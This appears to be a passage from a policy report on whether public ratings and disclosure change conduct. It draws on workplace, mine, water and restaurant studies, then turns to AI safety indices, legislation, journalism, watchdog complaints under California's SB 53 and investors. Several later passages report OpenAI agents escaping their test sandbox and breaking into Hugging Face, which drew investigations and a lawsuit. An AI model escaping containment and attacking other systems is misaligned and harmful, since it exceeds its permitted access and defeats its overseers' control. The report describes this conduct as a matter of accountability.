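The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. In 2009 it began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000. David Michaels, who ran the agency, hoped the publicity would teach and deter nearby employers in the same industry, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

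OSHA publicized a $41,000 fine but not a $39,000 one, because only the first was above the $40,000 threshold, though the two employers had probably behaved much alike. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold to estimate how publicity affected other employers, drawing on about 150,000 inspections, according to Benevit's summary. Inspectors had visited and fined employers on both sides of the threshold, so the difference between them reflects the publicity rather than the inspection.

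Vincent Salandro reported in a trade-press summary that after OSHA issued a press release about one facility, other facilities in the same industry within three miles had 73% fewer violations. The effect weakened with distance but was detectable up to 31 miles away. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

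Press releases could not replace OSHA's inspections, because each release described violations that an inspector had found and a fine that the agency had imposed. The releases also reminded nearby employers that OSHA was active in their area and issued large fines. Some of the improvement may have come from fear of a fine, although Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly wanted to avoid costly responses from their workers.

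The size of the effect is a little uncertain because researchers can count violations only at facilities that OSHA inspects. If a press release changed which facilities OSHA inspected, perhaps by prompting more complaints from workers, the comparison could be misleading. Johnson's *Online Appendix* sets out this problem formally.

Workers' role also means the same policy could have less effect elsewhere. In an article based on an interview with Johnson, the American Economic Association noted that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect of press releases. Both make it harder for workers to learn about a violation and act on it. AI developers' employees are relatively well placed to respond, since many have skills that rival developers want, and they follow news about their industry closely.

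Unlike AI ratings, OSHA's releases concern specific violations at named workplaces and come out soon after the agency acts. AI raters could imitate this by publishing serious findings, such as a missing model card, as soon as they confirm them instead of waiting for the next edition. But an employer that read about a neighbour's fine also knew that an inspector might visit it next, and AI raters could not easily reproduce that threat because they cannot demand entry to a developer's offices.

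### Putting public information where people will see it

The federal government has inspected American mines closely for decades. Its inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration posts the violations they find on its website. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later, Congress required companies listed on American stock markets to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports.

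The law required mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports. The same records were already online, so the public learned almost nothing new, and researchers could study the effect of presentation alone. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), by Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, compared mines whose owners had to follow the new rule with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines made real changes and that improving safety slightly reduced their productivity.

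Christensen and his co-authors think investors were part of the reason. Anyone could have looked up a mine's violations before 2010, but a fund manager with hundreds of holdings was unlikely to search a government database for each one. Executives knew that the manager would read the annual report anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the explosion happened at a listed company's mine and may have put more pressure on other listed companies than on private ones.

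*Digitizing Disclosure* found something similar for restaurants. Researchers worked with San Francisco and the review website Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added a prominent alert to the pages of restaurants with the worst scores, which reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to get a second one.

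Drinking water is a harder test of disclosure because most households cannot change their supplier. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report or otherwise deliver it directly, while states can let smaller ones publish it in a newspaper.

Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 for *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). Larger utilities that had to mail water-quality reports to customers reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Larger utilities can afford better engineers and equipment, so they might have improved faster anyway. But the result suggests disclosure can improve a monopoly's compliance, perhaps because managers dislike angry calls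 from customers and local politicians.

Some of the apparent improvement in water quality may not have been real. Under the rule for coliform bacteria, a large system broke the law if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. A utility with three positive samples out of 40 was at 7.5%, but 20 more clean samples would bring it to exactly 5% and avoid a violation. *Sampling Out* (2009), a later paper by Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe, found evidence that some Massachusetts systems did take extra samples for this purpose. An AI developer that reports its own test results has a similar opportunity if nobody fixes in advance how many times it can run a test.

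AI ratings mostly appear on the raters' own websites, where the most likely readers are people who already care about AI safety. Raters could instead try to get a few findings into documents that a particular audience has to read, such as a hospital's purchasing questionnaire or an insurer's application form. A purchasing manager who would never open an 80-page index might well notice a one-line finding that a supplier has no safety framework. Raters would have to persuade others to include their findings, because they cannot require it as Congress did for mines.

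Specific findings would suit such documents better than total scores. Mine owners had to report violations that an inspector had already recorded, so investors could largely trust the reported number.

### How AI ratings compare

These cases differ in whether anyone could measure the outcome, whether inspection or compulsory testing produced the information, who could act on it, and what penalty followed a bad result. The last row describes current AI ratings on the same points.

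| Case | Measurable outcome | Inspection or compulsory testing | Audience able to act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Hygiene scores and revenue, but illness only poorly | Unannounced inspections, about two a year | Diners | Lost customers, or closure in severe cases |
| Hospital report cards | Deaths after surgery | Compulsory clinical data | Patients, referring doctors and insurers | Lost patients and reputation |
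| Workplace press releases | Violations and injuries | OSHA inspections | Workers and local newspapers | A fine, then publicity |
| Mine-safety records | Citations and injuries | Frequent federal inspections | Investors | Fines, and possibly a lower share price |
| Drinking-water reports | Contaminants and violations | Compulsory laboratory tests | Customers and local politicians | Enforcement by the state |
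| AI ratings | Disclosures and some test results, but rarely harm | None | Employees, and potentially customers, investors and legislators | None attached to the score |

AI ratings have part of the first feature. Anyone can count disclosures, and some ratings draw on benchmark results, but neither measures harm. The worst harms that the raters worry about have not happened, so no study could show that a rating had reduced them. Even in the restaurant research, Los Angeles County's average of 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s was too few to reveal a moderate effect reliably.

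Because deadly explosions are rare, mine regulators count violations and minor injuries, which are much more common. With a compulsory register of incidents, AI raters could track more frequent failures, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or a safeguard failing in use.

The biggest difference between these disclosures and the ratings of AI developers is that the raters have no equivalent of inspection. The best evidence that publicity improved conduct comes from workplaces, mines and water utilities, which were already subject to inspections or compulsory tests and to penalties for violations. The studies therefore measure what publicity added to enforcement, not what it can achieve alone, and they are not grounds for assuming that a low grade for an AI developer could have an effect anything like that of an OSHA press release. The pollution studies support this caution, since firms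 responded more to KLD's private ratings in heavily regulated industries.

A developer's employees could respond to a poor rating by pressing for changes or leaving, and large customers could take their business elsewhere, so AI ratings are not obviously worse placed to have an effect than the water reports. But few people see an AI developer's grade when they are about to sign a contract or accept a job, whereas diners see a restaurant's grade at the door, just before they decide where to eat.

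Even a scheme with all four features can have bad results. The hospital report cards measured deaths, used compulsory data, reached people who could choose another hospital and threatened surgeons' reputations. In their early years, the report cards still seem to have harmed the sickest patients, because surgeons could improve their results by changing whom they treated. If AI ratings gain influence, developers will have stronger reasons to look for similar shortcuts, so raters would be wise to check whether each indicator can be gamed before persuading customers or governments to rely on it.

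## Whether legislatures use the ratings

Legislatures could borrow a rating's indicators when they write rules for the whole industry, or their members could treat a low score as grounds for questioning a particular developer. Recent legislation overlaps somewhat with the Transparency Index, but there is little sign that legislators drew on the index. The best-known cases of legislators questioning developers by name followed an incident, a leak or a broken promise.

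### The claim that the index shaped legislation

Wan and colleagues make the strongest claim for the Transparency Index, writing that major policy efforts "incorporated" the first edition. They name the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress, but don't say which provisions incorporated it. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues had described the same two texts only as examples of governments intervening to increase transparency.

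The index team's earlier work helps to test the claim. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compared the original 100 indicators with six government policies as they stood in February 2024. The table shows how many indicators had a counterpart in each policy.

| Policy | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
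| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (US bill) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 code of conduct | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The other 57 indicators had no counterpart in any of the six policies. Many of the matches were fairly shallow. For example, five of the policies call for a description of a model's limitations, while the index also has an indicator for demonstrating them.

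Overlap between a law and the index is weak evidence of influence, because any list of what AI developers should disclose will probably include training data, known risks and test results. The White House commitments match seven of the index's indicators, but the first companies signed them three months before the index came out. A law would show influence only if it contained something that was in the index and was unlikely to have come from anywhere else.

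### The EU AI Act

The index had little time to influence the Act. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, the index appeared in October, and negotiators reached political agreement in December. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani said he hoped the results would help the EU with its next draft. But according to the same article, Parliament's position already required developers to disclose some of what the index measured.

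Parliament's text already required most of the disclosures that ended up in the Act. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) compared that text with the final law and with a proposal that Stanford researchers published in December 2023, and found that the three largely agreed on what developers should disclose. Most of the overlap between the index and the Act therefore probably predates the index.

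The main change between June and December was a move away from public disclosure, the issue that mattered most to the index team. Parliament's text had emphasised disclosure to the public, as had the Stanford proposal. Most of the final Act's 25 requirements for general-purpose models make developers give information to authorities or to companies that build on their models. Only one requires them to publish something, a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data. A developer could comply with all the others and earn no points on an index that scores public information.

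The Act's wording matches the Stanford proposal more closely in one place. Parliament had wanted the summary to cover copyrighted training data specifically, and both the proposal and the final Act dropped the reference to copyright. But the index scored developers on whether they disclosed the copyright status of their data, so this change took the law further from the index. The proposal also came out as the negotiations were ending, so it may have reflected a compromise that negotiators were already considering.

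Bommasani and colleagues say they "extensively engaged" with EU legislators in the months after Parliament's vote, and the Act has the two-tier structure they favoured, with stricter duties for the most important models. But negotiators chose computing power as the default way to identify those models, while the researchers had preferred market impact. The negotiators also left out two Stanford recommendations that would have done a lot for external oversight: access to models for independent auditors, and a system for users and other outsiders to report harm.

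### The American bill

Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* in the US House of Representatives on 22 December, nine weeks after the first index. The bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to set disclosure standards for developers. It listed information for the FTC to consider including, such as the sources and size of the training data, how the developer labelled the data, and the computing power used.

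Half of the bill's 20 matches with the index are in the upstream domain, where developers had scored worst. The sponsors may have read the index and tried to fill the gaps it found, or they may have been responding to the problems listed in the bill's findings. The findings cite three copyright lawsuits over AI, including Getty Images' case against Stability AI, and describe inaccurate and biased answers in areas such as health and lending. The sponsors gave similar reasons in their announcement, published as Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023).

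Neither document mentions the index, which is surprising if it was an important source. Bommasani and colleagues had found that none of the ten developers disclosed the copyright status of its training data, an ideal statistic for the sponsors.

The Stanford researchers did influence the bill, but through older work. Bommasani, Percy Liang and many colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" in a 2021 report, and the bill's definition, which begins with a model "trained on broad data", closely follows theirs. This shows that academic work can shape a bill's wording.

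According to LegiList, the House sent the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and took no further action before that Congress ended.

In March 2026, Beyer introduced a new version, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, with Sara Jacobs and the Republican Mike Lawler. It is stronger in that the FTC would have to require eight types of information instead of only considering them, but it would apply to far fewer companies. It raises the threshold for coverage from the 2023 bill's 30,000 monthly users to ten million, although a model can also qualify through its capabilities, downloads or the computing power used to train it. Fully open-source models are exempt.

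The changes do not bring the bill closer to the index. The 2023 index recommended that policymakers concentrate on the lowest-scoring areas, such as data labour and downstream impact. Yet the 2026 bill drops the earlier item on how developers label their data and still has no item on who uses the models. It adds an item on how developers monitor and respond to adverse incidents, which is close to adverse event reporting, a subject the original index did not cover. It also calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of data sources, a phrase that most likely came from the EU AI Act.

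Developers could reach the sponsors more directly. In *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors had held "lots of conversations with all these foundation models", presumably meaning the companies, and had tried to "minimize objections". The announcement, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), lists endorsements by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Mental Health America and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It doesn't mention the index either. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* still showed the bill in committee in June 2026.

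This evidence is too weak to say that either text "incorporated" the index, though staff in Brussels or Washington may have read it and found it useful.

### Index authors as advisers

The people behind the index have had a clearer influence than the index. After the AI Act became law, the EU needed a code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models could comply with it. The European Commission says its AI Office, which supervises these models, appointed chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Bommasani was a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright, and his name is on the first draft, which Oliver, Peukert and colleagues released in November 2024, and on the transparency chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

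The chapter contains a standard form on which developers record facts such as the computing power and energy they used for training. It looks quite similar to the structured reports that the index team had been asking companies to write. Bommasani and colleagues had also argued in early 2024 that governments' requirements were too vague and needed a precise format of this kind. If the index has influenced European rules at all, this form is the most likely example.

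But the Act had already settled most of what the form must cover, and a vice-chair's job was to guide discussions among developers and many others, so it is hard to credit any particular line to him. The form also shares the Act's drawback, because developers provide it to regulators and business customers, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing it.

Companies that signed the code scored slightly higher in the 2025 Transparency Index than those that did not. The code is unlikely to have caused the difference, because the index team requested reports in April 2025 and the code was not finished until July. Companies that were already more open were probably more willing to sign.

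Participation in the index halved that year, even though Bommasani, one of the people scoring developers, was also helping to draft rules that would affect them. This dual role could have given developers a reason to cooperate, but if so, the reason was weak.

California Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI policy, and Bommasani was one of the lead writers of its June 2025 report. Three months later, the state legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office said that the bill enacts the group's recommendations.

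The report may have had less effect than this short, well-documented path from an index author to a statute suggests. Wiener's previous AI bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, already included safety protocols, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The experts made these ideas more respectable after the veto and probably made it easier for Newsom to sign the second bill. Safety protocols are also closer to what SaferAI rates than to most of what the Transparency Index covers.

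Scoring companies is good preparation for this kind of work, because a rater learns what developers already disclose, what they refuse to, and which excuses are reasonable. The index may also have helped Bommasani get these roles, although he was well known in AI policy before it. This would be a benefit of the index, but it depends on a few people being available when a government needs them, and it doesn't require any legislator to look at a score.

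### The 2023 British exercise

In the autumn of 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government got six large AI companies to release their safety policies simply by asking. The companies released them on 27 October, the same day the government published a list of 42 best practices in nine categories.

Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and Zach Stein-Perlman, who later created AI Lab Watch, then scored the policies against the government's list. They gave two points where a policy met a practice, one where it might have, and none where it failed to, and at least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

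The reviewers called it a rapid review, and the scores are rough. A company that possibly met every practice but clearly met none would have scored 50%, more than Meta got. Anthropic lost points on data controls apparently because it misread the government's question as being only about users' data, so that score is weak evidence of how well the company looks after its training data.

The exercise had an advantage over most ratings because a government had set the standard. Companies could not easily dismiss it as a campaign group's preference, and the researchers could tell the government where its list was weak. For example, all six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the practice was too vague.

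However, the companies disclosed this information because the British government asked for it, and the scores came afterwards. A government about to hold a summit can evidently get answers that a university cannot. Anthropic and Microsoft both responded to the government, but neither wrote a report for the Transparency Index in 2025.

The researchers most wanted the companies to publish responsible scaling policies, an early name for safety frameworks. Only Anthropic had done so. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. The review may have helped a little by showing how few existed. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had told the British government the previous October that they were already preparing theirs, so those two would probably have published them anyway.

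### Scrutiny of named developers

Legislators come closer to external oversight when they ask a particular developer to explain what it did than when they write general rules. The table shows four prominent cases, with each developer's latest overall grade from the Future of Life Institute.

| Date | Developer | Who asked | What prompted it | Grade at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Five US senators | Reports of employees' complaints about safety testing and exit agreements | None yet |
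| August 2025 | Meta | Senator Josh Hawley | Leaked rules that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children | D |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | 60 UK parliamentarians | Late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro | C- |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Senator Josh Hawley | OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | C |

In the British letter, an open letter organised by PauseAI, the group accused Google of violating a pledge that it and other companies had made in Seoul to report publicly on the risks of their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a short model card, and longer to publish a fuller report. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

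This complaint did not require a rating, because anyone could compare the release date with the documents' date. The pledge mattered more, because it made the late document a broken commitment and gave parliamentarians something specific to ask about. But the signatories acted as individuals, without the powers of a parliamentary committee, so Google could give a general answer without penalty.

In 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI said it would, but described the 20% as covering safety efforts across the entire company. The original promise, made in 2023, was for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The broader scope made the promise easier to keep, and the senators had no independent figures to check whether OpenAI was meeting even that version.

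Hawley's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI, which Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, followed a break-in that had harmed another company. The Future of Life Institute had published its latest grades in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI's C was the second-best of the nine grades, so a senator using them to choose a company to investigate would have been unlikely to start with OpenAI.

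The same is true of Google DeepMind, which ranked third when the parliamentarians wrote their letter. If low grades prompted scrutiny, xAI would have been a more likely target than either company. It is American, so Congress can easily call its executives to testify, and its grade fell from a D to an F in 2026. Four cases are too few to prove much, and large companies attract attention because more people use their products. Still, these cases give no reason to think that legislators choose which companies to question because they rank low.

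A legislator can learn from an incident which company to write to, what to ask and why voters might care. Raters' specific findings provide more of this information than their grades do. For instance, SaferAI's complaint about Grok 4's missing model card is almost the same as the one the parliamentarians made about Google.

Legislators' staff might still have used an index in these cases to find out what other companies disclose and to write better questions, without naming it. There does not seem to be a published count of how often hearing transcripts, committee reports and members' letters cite either index. Such a count would need to separate citations by legislators from citations by witnesses, because a rater who mentions their own index in written testimony shows only that a committee invited them or accepted their submission.

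News coverage is not a good substitute for a count of this kind. *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (Axios, 2023) covered an earlier Stanford exercise that scored developers against Parliament's version of the AI Act. It appeared on the day of a House Science Committee hearing on AI. Four months later, *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (Axios, 2023) covered the first Transparency Index on the day of a Senate forum. It said the index was putting new pressure on legislators but did not name any who had felt it.

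### Slow influence

Defenders of ratings can fairly reply that research rarely changes policy through citations. In a 1980 paper, the sociologist Carol Weiss used the term "knowledge creep" for the usual process, in which officials absorb ideas from many studies over several years and later use them without remembering their sources. On this view, the index could have made it seem normal to expect more disclosure from AI developers, even if no bill ever mentions the index.

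The history of the term "foundation model" supports part of this reply. The term took about two years to get from an academic report into the European Parliament's text, and few of the legislators who voted on that text could have said who coined it. But the history also shows that slow influence can leave visible evidence, and after three years there is much less evidence of the index's influence.

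Transparency was also popular among policymakers before the index came out, as Parliament's vote and the White House commitments show. Bommasani himself said at the launch that transparency was already a major priority for many governments. The index may have helped to keep it a priority, but its effect would be almost impossible to distinguish from that of copyright lawsuits, frightening incidents and the growing use of AI.

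The 57 indicators that matched none of the six policies offer a better test of the index's influence, because a legislator would be less likely to arrive at them independently. They include most of the index's questions about the people who label training data and about which countries and industries use a model. The 2026 bill in Congress doesn't require either kind of information. If future laws do, in wording close to the index's, the case for slow influence will be much more convincing.

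## Journalists, campaign groups, investors and business customers

Journalists, campaign groups, investors and business customers can act on a rating without waiting for a new law. A reporter can ask a company to explain its score, a campaign group can take a rater's finding to a regulator, and investors and business customers can withhold money. If ratings lead to oversight, the effect might well appear among these groups first.

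### What reporters did with the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute released its latest index on 7 July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* and the American public radio item *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) both led with the finding that large developers had weakened their safety commitments. This was a good choice, because a reporter can learn more by asking a company why it rewrote a promise than by asking why it got a C. The AFP story that NDTV carried focused more on the ranking, and it placed DeepSeek fifth in one place and eighth, the correct position, in another.

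Neither Axios nor AFP quoted a reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, the four companies that the Institute said had retreated from their pledges to pause. Mistral, which had come last, was the only company whose reply appeared in either story, and it objected to the method. The reporters may have contacted the others and received nothing they thought worth printing. Either way, a company with a middling grade seems able to stay silent with little consequence, since its rivals' grades are similar and reporters can't compel an answer.

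Coverage of the previous edition was similar. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Tech Brew newsletter article that Fortune republished, described the grades and quoted Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, at length, but quoted none of the eight companies.

Tegmark told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now answered the Institute's survey, whereas few had shown interest at first. Influence on staff is plausible, since Honig and Weaver found it among aid donors. But recent response figures don't show growing interest. Five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition and five of nine for July 2026. Meta started answering, xAI stopped, and Mistral, which was newly added, did not reply. Tegmark also told Kulp that Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy,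 which is a more specific improvement, though only in disclosure.

Only two weeks after the index came out, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave reporters a chance to follow up the July findings. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED covered the attack in detail. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited the index's finding about weakened pledges and quoted a member of the Institute's staff. The finding served only as background, and KQED did not need the index to learn of the attack. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

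KQED's own reporting was more useful to legislators because it pointed out a gap they could fix: California's new AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. In August OpenAI asked the state to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models for this kind of behaviour during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The attack was embarrassing enough that it could have prompted this request without KQED's article or the index.

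### What reporters give the raters

Raters get much of their information from reporters. The Institute relies on investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies do not disclose, and Axios lists reporting among the sources for the Institute's grades. For example, reports about sexual images made with Grok counted against xAI. In the July edition, the Institute criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and AFP mentioned this alongside media reports that the US government had used the company's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

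Grades that rely on news reports have two drawbacks. A reader who sees a news report, then a grade based on it, then a news story about the grade may think that three sources agree when there is only one. Reporters also watch some companies more closely than others. Some panellists noted that there were no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, but this may only mean that fewer reporters have sources there.

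Reporters can also prompt official scrutiny without a rater's help. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated (Office of the Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The letter cites an article in Tom's Hardware and a Reuters story from 24 July, in which sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. Within a month of the attack, the officials knew who the victim was, when it happened and what OpenAI had allegedly failed to do, which is much more than they could have learned from the company's grade.

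### Complaints that name a duty and a breach

A campaign group can publicise a company's poor grade, but the company can reply that it disagrees with the rater's standards. A complaint is harder to dismiss if it names the company's duty, an act that breached it, and an authority that can enforce it. The Institute's grade for safety frameworks gives a campaigner none of these, because the panel applies the Institute's standards, combines many practices into one letter, and addresses the result to the public.

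Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes a more specific kind of complaint possible, that a company broke the law by not following its own policy. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, has used the law against OpenAI twice.

The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI had classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Midas argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any such model, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

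OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had not found this in its tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Midas answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work.

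A court could decide what the framework meant by reading it, but would find it harder to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI says it has no definitive test and relies on proxies. OpenAI's interpretation may be defensible, but a duty is fairly weak if the company can settle its meaning on the day it releases the model. Stelling and colleagues had found discretionary wording in most safety frameworks, and this dispute shows why it is reasonable to mark frameworks down for it.

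Midas's second allegation was easier to check. In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give each risk a tier from one to three. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that none of the company's three major releases since May had come with tiers. Midas counted these omissions as at least three breaches.

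OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But according to Midas, the older framework does not cover loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just made prominent. Anyone can see from the three models' safety documents that the tiers are missing, but finding out whether OpenAI's staff had assigned tiers without publishing them would require access to the company's records.

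The outcome so far is unclear. In February the California Attorney General's office, which enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In September it announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November it sued the company. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a case about that attack and the testing practices behind it. Neither that article nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions Midas. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

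The state sued OpenAI after Midas had complained about it, but there is no good evidence that the complaints led to the lawsuit. The attack had harmed another company and drawn national attention, so the Attorney General would probably have acted anyway. Midas's allegations may still be useful if the state later adds claims under SB 53, since the group has already compared OpenAI's commitments with its releases.

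Even California's Attorney General, who has subpoena power, has had trouble getting answers from OpenAI. The state says the full extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has been open about the attack and has cooperated with the Attorney General. It also objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

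Other groups have taken complaints about OpenAI to the same office. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced a letter in which more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked the Attorney General to revisit the agreement that let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company. They cited new evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain concentrates on the 20 concessions that OpenAI made to California and Delaware in return for the restructuring. In its *Update* (2026), the group says the most important is the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Like Midas, these groups rely on obligations that OpenAI has accepted and that a public official can enforce.

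Raters could help these groups with little extra work. SaferAI already publishes a quotation from the relevant safety framework for each of its scores. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to follow their own frameworks, so a list of those quotations is close to a list of legal duties, and a campaigner could check each new release against it. The law also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to breach. Raters could counteract this, since a vaguer framework would get a lower score from SaferAI.

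### Whether small raters can last

A developer has less reason to improve its score if it doubts that anyone will score it again. AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman ran alone and without funding, appears to have had no updates since September 2025, four months after he announced a rebuilt scorecard. Such scores go out of date quickly, for instance when a company rewrites its safety framework, as Anthropic has since done. Some of his work survives because the Institute built on his list of companies' safety research, which is a good argument for raters to publish their evidence in a form others can take over.

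Larger raters also depend on a few people. One of the Transparency Index's leads left for Google, a company the index scores, and other researchers who know enough to rate developers will get similar job offers.

Watchdogs also face legal pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Midas and people at Encode, the campaign group whose founder sits on the Institute's panel. The Decoder says OpenAI wanted all of Midas's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. The company said the subpoenas were part of its legal battle with Musk and were meant to preserve evidence, but the recipients saw them as intimidation. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if it had asked.

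OpenAI had a legitimate interest in learning whether Musk was paying its critics. Its subpoena went far beyond that, because a watchdog's messages to lawmakers and reporters mostly concern other subjects. The subpoena did not silence Midas, which made both of its SB 53 allegations afterwards. But a small group must find money for lawyers, and former employees may be less willing to talk to a watchdog if their old employer could obtain the messages. Raters need information from former employees because company documents leave so much out.

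### Investors

Shareholders have sometimes pressed technology companies successfully, as they did with Apple over its human rights policy in 2020. They have also shown interest in AI. In February 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. But the proposal concerned Apple's use of AI in its own business, and shareholders can vote on such proposals without consulting a rating.

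Until recently, ordinary shareholders had little access to Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers that the Institute grades most highly, because both were private. Google's parent company and Meta have long been publicly traded, but their founders control a majority of the votes.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted on the day, may change this somewhat. A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. This gives the company a much stronger reason to be accurate than the Institute's survey does. Raters could compare what Anthropic tells investors with what it says in its safety framework. They could start with its weakened pledge to pause, because shareholders have a financial interest in knowing when the company would delay a release.

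The new shareholders may not want the same things as the raters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. Investors who need revenue to grow fast enough to cover such commitments would probably dislike a pause. Shareholders who want to raise safety will have to wait, since American rules have long required them to own their shares for at least a year before making a proposal. A vote at Anthropic on a proposal from someone who bought in the offering is therefore unlikely before late 2027.

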